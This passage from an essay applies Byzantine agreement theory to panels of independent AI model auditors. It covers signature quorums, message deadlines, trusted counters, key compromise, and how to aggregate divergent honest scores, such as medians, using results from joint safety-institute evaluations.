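With 2f + 1 members, a majority vote over the agreed list is safe. If all honest auditors reported the same value, it appears at least f + 1 times, and the liars can supply at most f entries against it. *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting* (Lenzen, Loss and colleagues, 2026) states that distributing one sender's value works for any f < n, while agreement on a verdict requires 2f < n. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) gives the same limit for what it calls strong agreement. Lamport's figure also suits the aircraft computers for which the theory was developed, because they compared several processors' results by majority vote and so needed most of the processors to be working anyway.

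### What a reader can check afterwards

A regulator who receives the finished record did not take part in the auditors' exchange and cannot reconstruct it from the messages. Decentralized Thoughts explains that an auditor must accept a report with two signatures if it arrives in round 2 but reject it if it arrives in round 3, and that the auditor cannot prove to an outsider when it arrived. The regulator therefore needs evidence that does not depend on timing, such as enough signatures on the final record.

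Let k be the number of signatures that the record needs in order to count as certified. The f faulty auditors may sign anything, so f signatures could all be theirs, while f + 1 must include an honest one. But the faulty auditors may also refuse to sign, which leaves only n − f signatures to collect. The panel therefore needs

f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f,

which is possible only if n is at least 2f + 1. The smallest panel that can both resist one liar and publish without its help has three members and requires two signatures.

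| Auditors (n) | Signatures required (k) | Liars who still cannot certify a record alone | Silent auditors who still cannot block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

A panel that fears a false record more than a missing one can require more signatures (a higher k). Seven auditors who require five signatures are safe from a false certificate even if four of them lie, but three who refuse to sign can stop publication. The panel must then also plan its exchange for four liars, which takes five rounds. For a panel of n auditors, the number of liars it can tolerate without a false certificate and the number of refusals it can tolerate and still publish always add up to n − 1. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) proves that no design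 can do better for readers who only listen.

Two certificates with the same sequence number cannot conflict if the auditors complete the signed exchange before signing a record. After the exchange, all honest auditors hold the same list and derive the same record from it. They sign that record and no other record under that number. Every certificate contains at least one honest signature, so every certificate with that number certifies that record.

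If the auditors sign too early, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose A measures 1, B measures 0, and C reports 1 to A and 0 to B. A counts two 1s and signs "crosses", B counts two 0s and signs "does not cross", and C signs both. The two contradictory records then each have two valid signatures.

Luo, Bhat and colleagues, in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*, found this flaw in Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit. Every hour, nine servers certify a list of the volunteer computers that carry the traffic, and a list needs five signatures. If eight servers are evenly split over an entry, an attacker who controls the ninth can make it tell each half that it agrees with them. Each half then signs its own version and the ninth server signs both, so each version has five signatures. The attacker can publish one version and show the other to a chosen victim.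 An archive of the published lists would not reveal the attack. Luo and colleagues built a monitor that compares what the servers hold, and Tor added the monitor to its code in 2023. To prevent the attack, they propose that the servers reach interactive consistency before they sign.

An audit panel should also define a final signature to mean that the panel agreed on this record, not that the signer measured the same result. If B measured 0 and the agreed list leads to "crosses", B should still sign, because the list includes its own result. An honest auditor that withholds its signature because it disagrees has the same effect on the quorum as a faulty one, and on a panel of three this lets C block publication.

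### Readers who face a dishonest half

Sridhar and colleagues show that no other kind of evidence can protect a reader who arrives after the event if half the panel is faulty. Suppose a panel of four has two honest members, C and D, and two faulty ones, A and B, who ignore them. C and D must eventually publish without the other two, and their record reads "does not cross". Meanwhile, A and B privately act out an exchange in which C and D are silent, and they produce a record that reads "crosses". A regulator who arrives later sees two complete sets of signed messages and can't tell which pair is honest, because it would see the same messages if A and B were the honest pair.

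A reader can do better by following the exchange as it happens, forwarding what it receives, and applying the auditors' own rules. It then reaches the same list as the honest auditors, even if most of the panel is faulty. A regulator could do this without a signing key. According to Lenzen and colleagues, Dolev and Strong showed that participants without keys can take part as long as at least f + 1 participants have them. Each round then has two steps, so that the regulator can pass a report to the auditors in time for them to sign it.

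Even a reader who arrives late benefits from contact with other readers. In one of Sridhar and colleagues' designs, readers send one another each certificate they receive and wait a fixed time before relying on it. If a conflicting certificate arrives during the wait, they rely on neither. These readers never accept contradictory records, however many auditors are faulty, but if half the auditors are dishonest, they can leave readers without any record.

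### Keys, key lists and the people who sign

Lamport writes in the later note that signatures in the 1980 paper were a metaphor, because they had to withstand only random faults. The 1982 paper gives an example of a signature scheme that would be adequate against a malfunctioning computer. The signer multiplies the message, written as a number, by a secret odd number and keeps the remainder after division by a power of two. A dishonest auditor could work out the secret from a single odd-numbered message and its signature. An audit panel therefore needs real cryptographic signatures and must protect the signing keys.

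A stolen key can hurt an auditor that has done nothing wrong. Suppose that C honestly reports 1, but B is a liar and has stolen C's key. B shows A a 0 with C's signature. To A it looks as if C has equivocated, so A records "no report" instead of C's true result. Gordon, Katz and colleagues, in *Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure*, worked out when a panel can still protect such victims. With a liars and s honest auditors whose keys have been stolen, where s is at least 1, it is possible only if

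2a + min(a, s) < n.

Four auditors can withstand one liar and one stolen key, but three cannot, because 2 + 1 is not less than 3. More generally, a panel of 2f + 1 auditors that actually has f liars cannot withstand even one stolen key. The procedure for four differs from SM(1) and works only if the thief cannot also impersonate C in direct conversation. A phone call to a known number would meet that condition.

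Stolen keys also weaken certificates. On a panel of three that requires two signatures, a dishonest B can certify any record with its own key and C's stolen one. A panel of four can prevent this by requiring three signatures, since B still controls only two and the three honest auditors can publish without B. For panels of three to six, Gordon and colleagues have procedures that handle every permitted mix of liars and stolen keys. They prove that no single procedure can do this for seven, so a panel of that size has to decide in advance which mix to guard against.

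The honest auditors must also hold the same list of public keys. If D gives A one key and B another, A will accept statements that B rejects, and the two can end up disagreeing just as they could without signatures. The auditors can prevent this by reading a hash of the list aloud at a meeting before testing begins. Readers also need the list, preferably from a separate source such as a regulator's website, because whoever controls the page that carries the record could replace the record, signatures and keys together. *Tight Bounds for Protocols with Hybrid Security* (Fitzi and Raub, 2009) describes procedures that withstand a certain number of faults even if the signatures or the key list fail.

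Failing to register one auditor's key can reduce the number of liars a panel can tolerate. Lenzen and colleagues show that if only s of n auditors have registered keys, the panel can agree on a verdict only if the number of liars is less than the larger of s/2 and n/3. A panel of seven can tolerate three liars if every auditor has a registered key, but only two if one key is missing. One missing key reduces the limit from two to one for a panel of five, and from one to zero for a panel of three.

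Auditors should sign more than the bare result. If A signs only the character "1", a liar can save the message and present it as A's result in next month's audit. To prevent this, Lamport and colleagues recommend adding a sequence number to each value. A signed audit report should also name the model and the test version, so that nobody can reuse it for another test in the same month.

A valid signature shows that somebody used the auditor's key, but not that the organisation approved the statement. If one analyst can sign from a laptop, a bribe to that analyst can make the organisation equivocate. Requiring two people to approve each signature makes this harder. But if every forwarded report has to wait a week for the legal department, an honest auditor will miss its deadlines and look faulty to the other auditors. The panel could therefore list two keys for each auditor, one that the project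 team uses during the exchange and one that only senior staff can use, for the final record. Readers would count only signatures made with the senior key.

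## Deadlines and delays: when the one-third limit returns despite signatures

Signed reports let three auditors tolerate one liar only if the auditors know the maximum time a message can take. They use this maximum to set the deadlines in SM(1). If their figure is too low, one liar can again make the two honest auditors publish contradictory records.

Suppose A has measured 1, B has measured 0 and C is faulty. They start at 9:00 on Monday and allow a day per message, so the exchange ends on Wednesday. But lawyers hold up everything that A and B send each other until Friday. C sends a signed 1 to A and a signed 0 to B, and forwards nothing. On Wednesday A has only its own 1 and C's 1, and B has only its own 0 and C's 0. A signs "crosses", B signs "does not cross" and C signs both, so each record has the two signatures it needs. On Friday A and B can compare C's two statements and see that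 C lied, but readers already have both records.

A cannot solve this by waiting to hear from B, because B might be the faulty one and never send anything, and then A would never publish.

### What the auditors can assume about delays

In a synchronous system, messages between honest participants always arrive within a known time. In an asynchronous system, they arrive eventually, but with no limit on the delay. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) studies cases in between. In one, a limit exists but nobody knows it. In another, everybody knows the limit, but it holds only after some unknown moment. Audit panels probably resemble the second case, because colleagues usually answer within a day, except during a dispute that could last a week or three months.

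A procedure for partial synchrony must never lead honest participants to different verdicts, even while messages are late. It may delay a verdict until messages have arrived on time for long enough, but it must then reach one.

Dwork and colleagues reject the alternative of treating anyone who misses a deadline as faulty. If the limit is too short, everybody may soon count as faulty, and the guarantees do not cover faulty participants. Late messages are also much more common than real failures. Suppose a panel of seven has planned for three liars, and two honest auditors miss the deadline because their lawyers are slow. Those two count toward the three, so the panel can withstand only one actual liar.

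### Why no procedure can save three auditors

The example with the lawyers shows only that SM(1) fails. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (2019) rules out every other procedure by comparing three situations.

| Situation | A measures | B measures | What C does | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has crashed | 1 | – | Honestly reports 1 | A decides 1 |
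| A has crashed | – | 0 | Honestly reports 0 | B decides 0 |
| C is faulty; messages between A and B are late | 1 | 0 | Acts towards A as if it had measured 1, and towards B as if it had measured 0 | A and B decide the same |

When C is faulty, A sees exactly what it would see if B had crashed and decides 1, while B sees what it would see if A had crashed and decides 0. The delay only has to last until both have decided. A and B can't choose a safe waiting time in advance because they don't know how long the delay will be.

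Signatures make no difference here because C doesn't forge anything. It signs everything with its own key, and the delay keeps A and B from comparing what they received.

The argument also covers larger panels of up to 3f members, because they can be split into three groups of at most f. Dwork and colleagues prove that 3f + 1 participants are enough under partial synchrony. The table gives the smallest panel that can guarantee a valid, unanimous verdict.

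| Possible faults | Known limit on delays | Partial synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and omissions | f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Lies, with signatures | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Lies, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

If message delays have no limit, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a verdict when even one participant may crash. Dwork and colleagues attribute this result to Fischer, Lynch and Paterson.

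### How many auditors two certificates share

Readers see only the certificates, so the panel must require enough signatures on each one, k, to rule out two conflicting certificates however late messages arrive. Two certificates carry 2k signatures, and there are only n auditors, so at least 2k − n auditors must have signed both. If a panel of four requires three signatures, at least 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 auditors must have signed both. For example, if A, B and D sign one certificate and B, C and D sign the other, B and D have signed both.

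An honest auditor signs only one record under each sequence number. Conflicting certificates are therefore impossible if the shared signers must include an honest one:

2k − n ≥ f + 1.

As with a deadline, the panel must also be able to publish without the f faulty auditors:

k ≤ n − f.

*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) calls these two properties quorum intersection and quorum availability. Setting k to its largest permitted value, n − f, in the first condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

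Four auditors with f = 1 meet both conditions at k = 3. Three auditors cannot meet them, because the first condition requires all three signatures and the second allows only two. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) describes the same conflict for any group of 2f + 1. It solves the conflict by assuming a known limit on delays, which also makes certificates of f + 1 signatures safe.

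| Auditors (n) | Signatures required (k) | Liars who still cannot create conflicting certificates | Silent auditors who still cannot block a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

When the deadline holds, the numbers of liars and refusals that a panel can tolerate add up to n − 1. Without a deadline, the number of liars plus twice the number of refusals equals n − 1, so tolerating one more refusal means tolerating two fewer liars. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (2023) notes that some applications need more protection against contradictions than against silence, so a panel may still prefer a high k.

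### How four auditors reach a verdict

The right k prevents contradictions but does not guarantee a record. If A and B sign "crosses" while C and D sign "does not cross", neither version has three signatures. The honest auditors cannot sign again under that number, so they need to agree before they sign.

In the procedure by Dwork and colleagues, the auditors take turns as coordinator. With four auditors and f = 1, a turn works like this:

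1. Each auditor sends the coordinator a signed list of the verdicts it can accept.
2. If three auditors accept the same verdict, the coordinator proposes it to everybody and attaches the three signed lists.
3. An auditor that receives a valid proposal locks the verdict, which means that it stops accepting the other one, and confirms this to the coordinator.
4. If three auditors confirm, the coordinator decides on that verdict.

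After each turn, the auditors show one another their locks. An auditor gives up its lock only on proof that three auditors have since accepted the other verdict.

Suppose a coordinator has decided on "crosses". At least two of the three confirmations came from honest auditors, who have locked "crosses". A proposal for "does not cross" would need three acceptances, but only the remaining honest auditor and the liar could accept it, so it cannot pass, however long the messages take. Late messages or a dishonest coordinator can waste a turn, but once messages arrive on time, each honest auditor reaches the verdict when its turn to coordinate comes.

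The liar cannot get honest auditors to accept a verdict that none of them measured, because each accepts a verdict only if it measured that verdict itself or if at least two others say they can accept it.

Without a reliable deadline, A, B and D cannot distinguish a crashed C from a slow one, so they must be able to finish without C's result. An honest auditor may therefore appear in the record as "no report", which makes full interactive consistency impossible. If C's result arrives later, the panel can add it in record number 2.

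### Three auditors: a deadline, a veto or a fourth member

A panel of three that worries about one liar has three options.

| Arrangement | One liar, messages on time | One liar, messages late | One auditor never signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three auditors, two signatures, fixed deadline | One record | Possibly two contradictory records | The other two publish |
| Three auditors, all must sign | One record or none | One record or none | No record |
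| Four auditors, three signatures | One record | One record, after messages start arriving on time | The other three publish |

Requiring all three signatures rules out conflicting certificates as long as one signer is honest. But it gives each auditor a veto, so a developer that wants no record has to win over only one of them. C could also refuse to sign until the others replace "crosses" with "approaches". An honest auditor whose lawyers are slow also blocks the record. A and B can still publish their own signed results, but readers will then have two separate audits instead of a panel record.

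Accepting two signatures after a fortnight would soften the veto but bring back the deadline. If messages between A and B are still delayed by then, C can sign one version with A and another with B.

The fourth auditor removes both problems but requires another full audit, and few organisations can do one. I still expect it to be worthwhile for a model that might be dangerous, because no single auditor can then spoil the record by lying or refusing to cooperate.

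Larger panels can plan for two cases at once. Blum, Katz and Loss (2019), in *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees*, asked when a single procedure can withstand x liars if messages arrive on time and a smaller number, y, if they don't. With signatures and shared random choices, it is possible only if

2x + y < n.

| Auditors (n) | Liars tolerated if the deadline holds (x) | Liars tolerated if it fails (y) |
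|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |

Five auditors cannot tolerate both x = 2 liars when messages arrive on time and y = 1 liar when messages are delayed. Each pair of honest auditors must be ready to finish without hearing from another pair, since the silent pair might be the two liars. If delays instead cut off two honest pairs from each other, the fifth auditor could lie to both and lead them to different results. A sixth auditor prevents this split.

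*Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) shows that a group must have more than 2x members even if nobody lies during the delay (y = 0). For example, if four honest auditors are each prepared to finish without any two of their colleagues, a delay can split them into two pairs that reach opposite verdicts.

### Devices that refuse to sign twice

Any two certificates must share at least f + 1 signers because liars may sign both versions. If nobody could sign both, one shared signer would be enough. The first condition would become 2k − n ≥ 1, and together with k ≤ n − f it would give n ≥ 2f + 1, so three auditors would be enough to tolerate one liar.

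A small piece of trusted hardware can enforce this. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) describes a device that consists of little more than a key and a counter that never goes backwards. When C asks its device to sign "does not cross" under number 1, the device signs, advances its counter, and will not sign anything else under that number. C can still lie or stay silent, but it cannot give A and B different statements with the same number.

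C might instead sign a 1 for A under number 47 and a 0 for B under number 55. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to stop this. Recipients can insist on seeing every statement in unbroken order, so B will not accept number 55 until it has seen number 47, which exposes the contradiction. Or a fixed rule can assign each step one identifier, such as "audit 12, record 1, round 1", and the device signs only one statement per identifier. The second method suits an audit panel, which has few steps and can list them in advance.

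The counter works only with signatures that auditors can forward. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues proved in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that neither tool alone lowers the 3f + 1 limit when delays are unbounded, but that 2f + 1 participants are enough with both. Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) explains the result with three participants. Suppose the auditors have counters but cannot forward proof of what they heard. A reports 1, its message to C is late, and B tells C that A said 0. B's counter does not prevent this, because B has told only one lie to one colleague. C cannot wait for A, which may have crashed after reporting to B, so C has to believe B.

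Even with both tools, 2f + 1 auditors get only weak agreement, which Alon, Merritt and colleagues (2005) distinguish from strong agreement in *Tight Bounds for Shared Memory Systems Accessed by Byzantine Processes*. In weak agreement, all honest participants reach the same verdict, but if any participant is faulty, that verdict may be one nobody proposed. Strong agreement requires that an honest participant proposed it, which is the usual validity condition for a yes-or-no verdict. Ben-David and Nayak point out that strong agreement without a reliable deadline still needs 3f + 1 participants.

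Three auditors show why. Suppose A reports 1, C reports 0 and B's messages are late:

- If C is lying and B has also measured 1, A must decide 1.
- If A is lying and B has also measured 0, C must decide 0.
- If B has crashed and the other two are honest, A and C each see the same messages as before, so they reach opposite verdicts.

Each liar here reports the same wrong result to everybody and otherwise follows the procedure, so the counters do not stop this. Three auditors with counters can avoid contradictory certificates, but one liar and a delay might lead them to certify "does not cross" when both honest auditors measured the opposite.

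The hardware can fail too. *Chimera* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discusses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that run code out of reach of the computer's owner. After a restart, such an environment reloads its saved state from a disk that the owner controls, so a dishonest owner can supply an old copy and make the device vote a second time. A separate counter that cannot be reset exposes the old copy. However, a crash between advancing the counter and saving the state can make recovery impossible if the counter was advanced first, or leave room for the attack if the state was saved first. Updating a hardware counter takes about 97 milliseconds, which would seriously slow a busy database but wouldn't matter to a panel that signs a few dozen statements. The auditors would worry more about whether they trust the manufacturer and whether each registered key is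 actually inside such a device.

A shared notice board can do more than a counter. Ben-David and Nayak consider memory in which each participant can write only in its own space but can read everyone else's. If A and B both post their results before reading the board, whoever posts second must see the other's result, so C can no longer leave both uninformed. The limit for strong agreement remains 3f + 1, and the board must show everyone the same contents.

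### Who can hold up a message in an audit

Time limits for messages between computers can be milliseconds, but auditors need a day or more because people have to write and approve each message. If legal review of each message may take five working days, SM(1) takes two weeks with three auditors, and SM(3) takes four weeks with seven. The exchange could easily outlast METR's ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. A panel will be tempted to set a one-day limit even though legal review may take longer.

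Confidentiality agreements are more dangerous than slow lawyers, because they can give control over the delay to someone with an interest in the result. Suppose each contract lets an auditor share findings with colleagues only after the developer has checked them for trade secrets. The developer could clear C's messages at once and hold those between A and B for a week. With C's help, it could obtain a "does not cross" certificate to show its customers, even if A and C have signed the opposite. Without a dishonest auditor, the delay could not produce two certificates, because an honest C would sign only one record.

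Even without the developer's involvement, C could write to the lawyers of A and B and allege that the drafts breach a confidentiality clause. Both firms might freeze their messages while they investigate, and C's complaint would seem responsible.

A procedure that is safe during delays cannot be guaranteed to finish by a particular day, and a developer that brings its launch forward puts pressure on the panel to skip the last round. The auditors should not skip it, because a liar can exploit a missing round as easily as a late message. If the panel has not finished by the launch date, each auditor could sign a dated statement saying so, which would not conflict with any later record. A regulator could also require the certificate before launch, so that any delay the developer caused would postpone its own launch. No single auditor should then have a veto, because one hostile auditor could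 use it to block the launch indefinitely.

The panel can avoid most of these delays by planning for them before testing begins. The contracts can allow auditors to send one another signed results without the developer's permission. The lawyers can approve a short standard form in advance, with the model, the test version, the verdict and a hash of the full report, so that nobody has to review each message. The auditors can then run the whole exchange during a video call, where a ten-minute limit per round is more credible than a one-day limit by email. But if B drops out of the call and does not answer the phone, A again cannot tell whether B is delayed or deliberately silent, so a panel of three should decide beforehand whether the other two may publish without B.

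## When honest auditors measure different results

The usual validity rule protects a panel's verdict only if every honest auditor got the same result. Early work on Byzantine agreement could often assume this, because working computers that run the same program on the same input get the same answer. But two evaluators who test the same AI model often get different results even though neither has done anything wrong.

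Pease and colleagues mention a mild version of this problem, in which processors get slightly different readings from a sensor. They suggest applying an averaging or filtering function to the agreed list of readings. An audit panel can do the same, but its readings may differ much more, so the choice of function can decide the verdict.

### How far apart honest evaluators can be

In October and November 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) presented the results as a trial of joint testing. It chose benchmarks that were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

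| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore used the same examples as the United States but at first scored 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. After they resolved these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

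The SQuAD 2.0 scores differed because the American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two teams deliberately kept theirs simple. The model scored 73.3 with one prompt and 82.7 with another, and both scores were correct. The stated margins of less than half a point evidently don't cover the choice of prompt, so a reader who had only the British result and its margin would not have known that the model could score 82.7.

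The institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran a more recent comparison, which Baek, Noh and colleagues published in June 2026 as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The institutes tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during routine office work, such as writing welcome emails from files that also contain passwords. Each institute contributed six scenarios, and both ran all twelve on the same three models, ten times per scenario. They used the same language model as a judge, with the same yes-or-no criteria for each task.

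But each institute built its own pipeline, the software that connects the agent to its tools and records what it does. In Singapore's, a simulated user and the agent took turns, while in Korea's the agent had to call the user as if the user were a tool. The table shows how often each model met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
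|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |
| Singapore's | B | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) |
| Singapore's | C | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Korea's | A | 12 of 56 (21.4%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) |
| Korea's | B | 20 of 55 (36.4%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| Korea's | C | 10 of 52 (19.2%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

The institutes' results were within five points of each other in five of the six comparisons and 23 points apart in the sixth. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in about 1% of comparisons, and in at least one of six about 6% of the time, so differences between the pipelines probably explain much of the gap. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built pipelines, even on the same test.

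Nearly all of this gap concerns correctness. Model B met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's. It met 91.3% of the individual correctness criteria in Singapore and 85.6% in Korea. The all-or-nothing score magnifies this difference because one missed criterion fails the whole run. For comparable results, a panel should therefore prefer the share of criteria met, unless a single failure would be dangerous.

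How auditors treat unfinished runs also affects scores. Singapore left out 17 runs of the Korean scenarios that reached its 60-step limit. Counting the five Model B runs among them as failures would lower that model's score from 36.4% to 33.3%.

### What the validity rules promise

Cachin, Mićić and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quick Order Fairness* that the standard rule does not restrict the outcome once honest participants propose different values. If two honest auditors measure 73.3 and 82.7, a procedure can satisfy the rule and still settle on a liar's 5 or 100. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no verdict, because when honest auditors disagree, each verdict has an honest supporter. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* gives the example of devices measuring a room's temperature. Their readings always differ slightly, so the rule never restricts the result.

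An obvious improvement is to require a result that some honest auditor actually measured. Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, showed that the number of honest participants this takes depends on how many values are possible. With m possible values, the panel needs

n > m × f.

Suppose a panel has three auditors, one of whom may be lying, and each reports a different verdict, "below", "near" or "above" the threshold. If the panel settles on "near", the auditor who reported it may be the liar, in which case no honest auditor measured it. The same is true of the other two verdicts. More generally, with m possible verdicts and up to f liars, a panel of m × f auditors can split so that f auditors report each verdict. Whichever verdict the panel then chooses, all the auditors who reported it may be liars.

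If up to f auditors lie and the honest auditors hold identical lists of reports, it is enough to have one more auditor than f times the number of possible verdicts. Some verdict must then appear more than f times, so at least one honest auditor reported it. This still works if a liar reports nothing, because the list then has one fewer report but also one fewer lie. With one liar, four auditors can choose among three verdicts, and seven can choose among six. With two liars, seven auditors can choose among only three.

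A score from 0 to 100 in whole numbers has 101 possible values, so a panel would need 102 auditors to withstand one liar. With one decimal place, it would need 1,002. *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) states this limit, as do Cachin and colleagues, who credit it to Fitzi and Garay. *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus* (Fitzi and Garay, 2002) gives much faster procedures that need the same number of participants. York University's *Exercise #6* (2008) asks students to prove a smaller case, that 13 participants cannot handle five values and three faults, which would require 16.

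Tolerating a silent auditor takes far fewer extra members than tolerating a liar. Siu, Chin and Yang (1998), in *Reaching strong consensus in the presence of mixed failure types*, found that a group with a liars and d silent members needs n > m × a + d when there are m ≥ 3 possible values. On the whole-number scale, each liar adds 101 to the required size and each silent auditor adds one. Without a reliable deadline, the panel must be able to finish with n − f reports, and the same counting argument raises the requirement to n > (m + 1) × f.

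A real panel can't meet these numbers for scores, so it has to accept a weaker guarantee. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) describes honest-range validity, which requires the result to lie between the lowest and highest honest values. The median, the middle entry of the sorted list, satisfies this rule when n is at least 2f + 1. If the median were higher than every honest score, at least f + 1 entries would have to come from liars, but there are only f liars. The same argument shows that the median can't be lower than every honest score. *AutoPilot* (2026) uses a proof of this kind to protect performance measurements in a network from manipulation.

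The argument requires 2f + 1 scores in the list itself. If four auditors must finish without one of them, the remaining three scores are still enough for f = 1. But the missing score may be honest, and it may be the highest.

### Records with more than one score

A median can mislead when the record contains two scores. Suppose auditor A finds that a model completes 90% of its tasks but handles data safely in only 50%, while auditor B finds 50% and 90%. Auditor C lies and reports 90% for both. The median of each score is 90%, so the record describes a model that is both capable and safe, although neither honest auditor found it to be both.

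A stricter rule, convex validity, would require the pair of scores to lie on the straight line between A's pair and B's. For two scores, according to *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, fewer than a third of the participants may be faulty if messages arrive on time, and fewer than a quarter if delays have no limit. A panel therefore needs four auditors in the first case and five in the second to withstand one liar.

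Rankings need a separate rule. On the Korean scenarios, Singapore's runs ranked Model B first for correctness, then C, then A, while Korea's ranked A first, then B, then C. *Byzantine Game Theory* describes Pareto validity, under which the published ranking must keep any order that all honest participants agree on. Here B must rank above C, but A may come anywhere. A majority vote on each pair of models may not produce a ranking, because even if everybody votes honestly, the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

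### What one liar can do with an honest gap

The SQuAD scores show how widely a result can vary and still satisfy the honest-range rule. Suppose auditors A and B are honest and measured 73.3 and 82.7, while C is the liar. The panel declares that the model "crosses" at 80 or above. All three auditors hold the same list and publish its median.

| C reports | Median | Verdict by median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
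| 0 | 73.3 | Does not cross | 52.0 |
| 77.5 | 77.5 | Does not cross | 77.8 |
| 80.1 | 80.1 | Crosses | 78.7 |
| 100 | 82.7 | Crosses | 85.3 |

If the panel used the mean, C could drag the published score down to 52. The median prevents that, but C can still place the median anywhere between 73.3 and 82.7, so C alone decides the verdict. C can do this with a plausible report, such as 80.1, which lies between two honest measurements.

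Before anyone reveals a score, the auditors could each add random characters to their own, hash the result, and exchange signed hashes. C would then have to choose what to report without knowing what A and B measured. This would prevent C from fine-tuning the median, but C could still decide the verdict, since reporting 85 would produce the same verdict as reporting 80.1.

Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for generals who have observed the same enemy and formed different opinions, but less reassuring for an audit, where one auditor may have tested the model better. If 80 were a danger threshold, B's honest score of 82.7 would show that the model can cross it with a good prompt, even though A measured 73.3.

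A lying auditor can shift the median less when the panel is larger. The next table shows where the median of the full list of scores can fall, with the honest scores numbered from lowest to highest.

| Auditors | Liars | Honest scores | Lowest possible median | Highest possible median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1st | 2nd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2nd | 3rd |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1st | 3rd |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 3rd | 4th |
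| 7 | 2 | 5 | 2nd | 4th |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1st | 4th |

With seven auditors and one liar, the median stays between the two middle honest scores, so an honest outlier no longer lets the liar shift the result further. *SENATE* (2018) uses a more general guarantee called median validity, which keeps the result within f places of the honest median. According to Xu and colleagues, no procedure can guarantee the exact honest median when there may be faults.

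The median is still a poor measure of the best the model can do. Suppose six honest auditors score 70, 72, 73, 75, 81 and 83. Whatever a seventh reports, the median is at most 75, although two honest auditors got the model past 80. Publishing the highest score would reflect their success, but one liar could then raise it to 100. The panel can instead publish the second-highest score or, with up to f liars, the (f + 1)th-highest. At least one honest auditor must have scored at least that high, so liars cannot raise the published score above the highest honest score. Here the published score is 81 if the liar reports 0 and 83 if it reports 100, so the model passes 80 either way.

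With three auditors, the second-highest score is the median, so this rule only helps larger panels.

### One number, a range or the full list

With a fourth auditor added, the panel has three honest members, A, B and C, who measured 73.3, 82.7 and 77.5, and one liar, D. The table compares what the panel could publish if D gives an absurdly low or absurdly high score.

| What the panel publishes | D reports 0 | D reports 100 |
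|---|---|---|
| Second-lowest score | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Second-highest score | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Mean after dropping the lowest and highest | 75.4 | 80.1 |
| Range of all scores | 0–82.7 | 73.3–100 |
| Range after dropping the lowest and highest | 73.3–77.5 | 77.5–82.7 |
| Verdict that at least three auditors support, otherwise "disputed" | Does not cross | Disputed |
| Full list | 73.3, 82.7, 77.5 and D's 0 | 73.3, 82.7, 77.5 and D's 100 |

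A list of four scores has two middle entries. In this example, the second-lowest can never reach 80, but the second-highest may. The panel has to choose which one to use before anyone has a score, so that its members don't argue for the one that gives the verdict they want.

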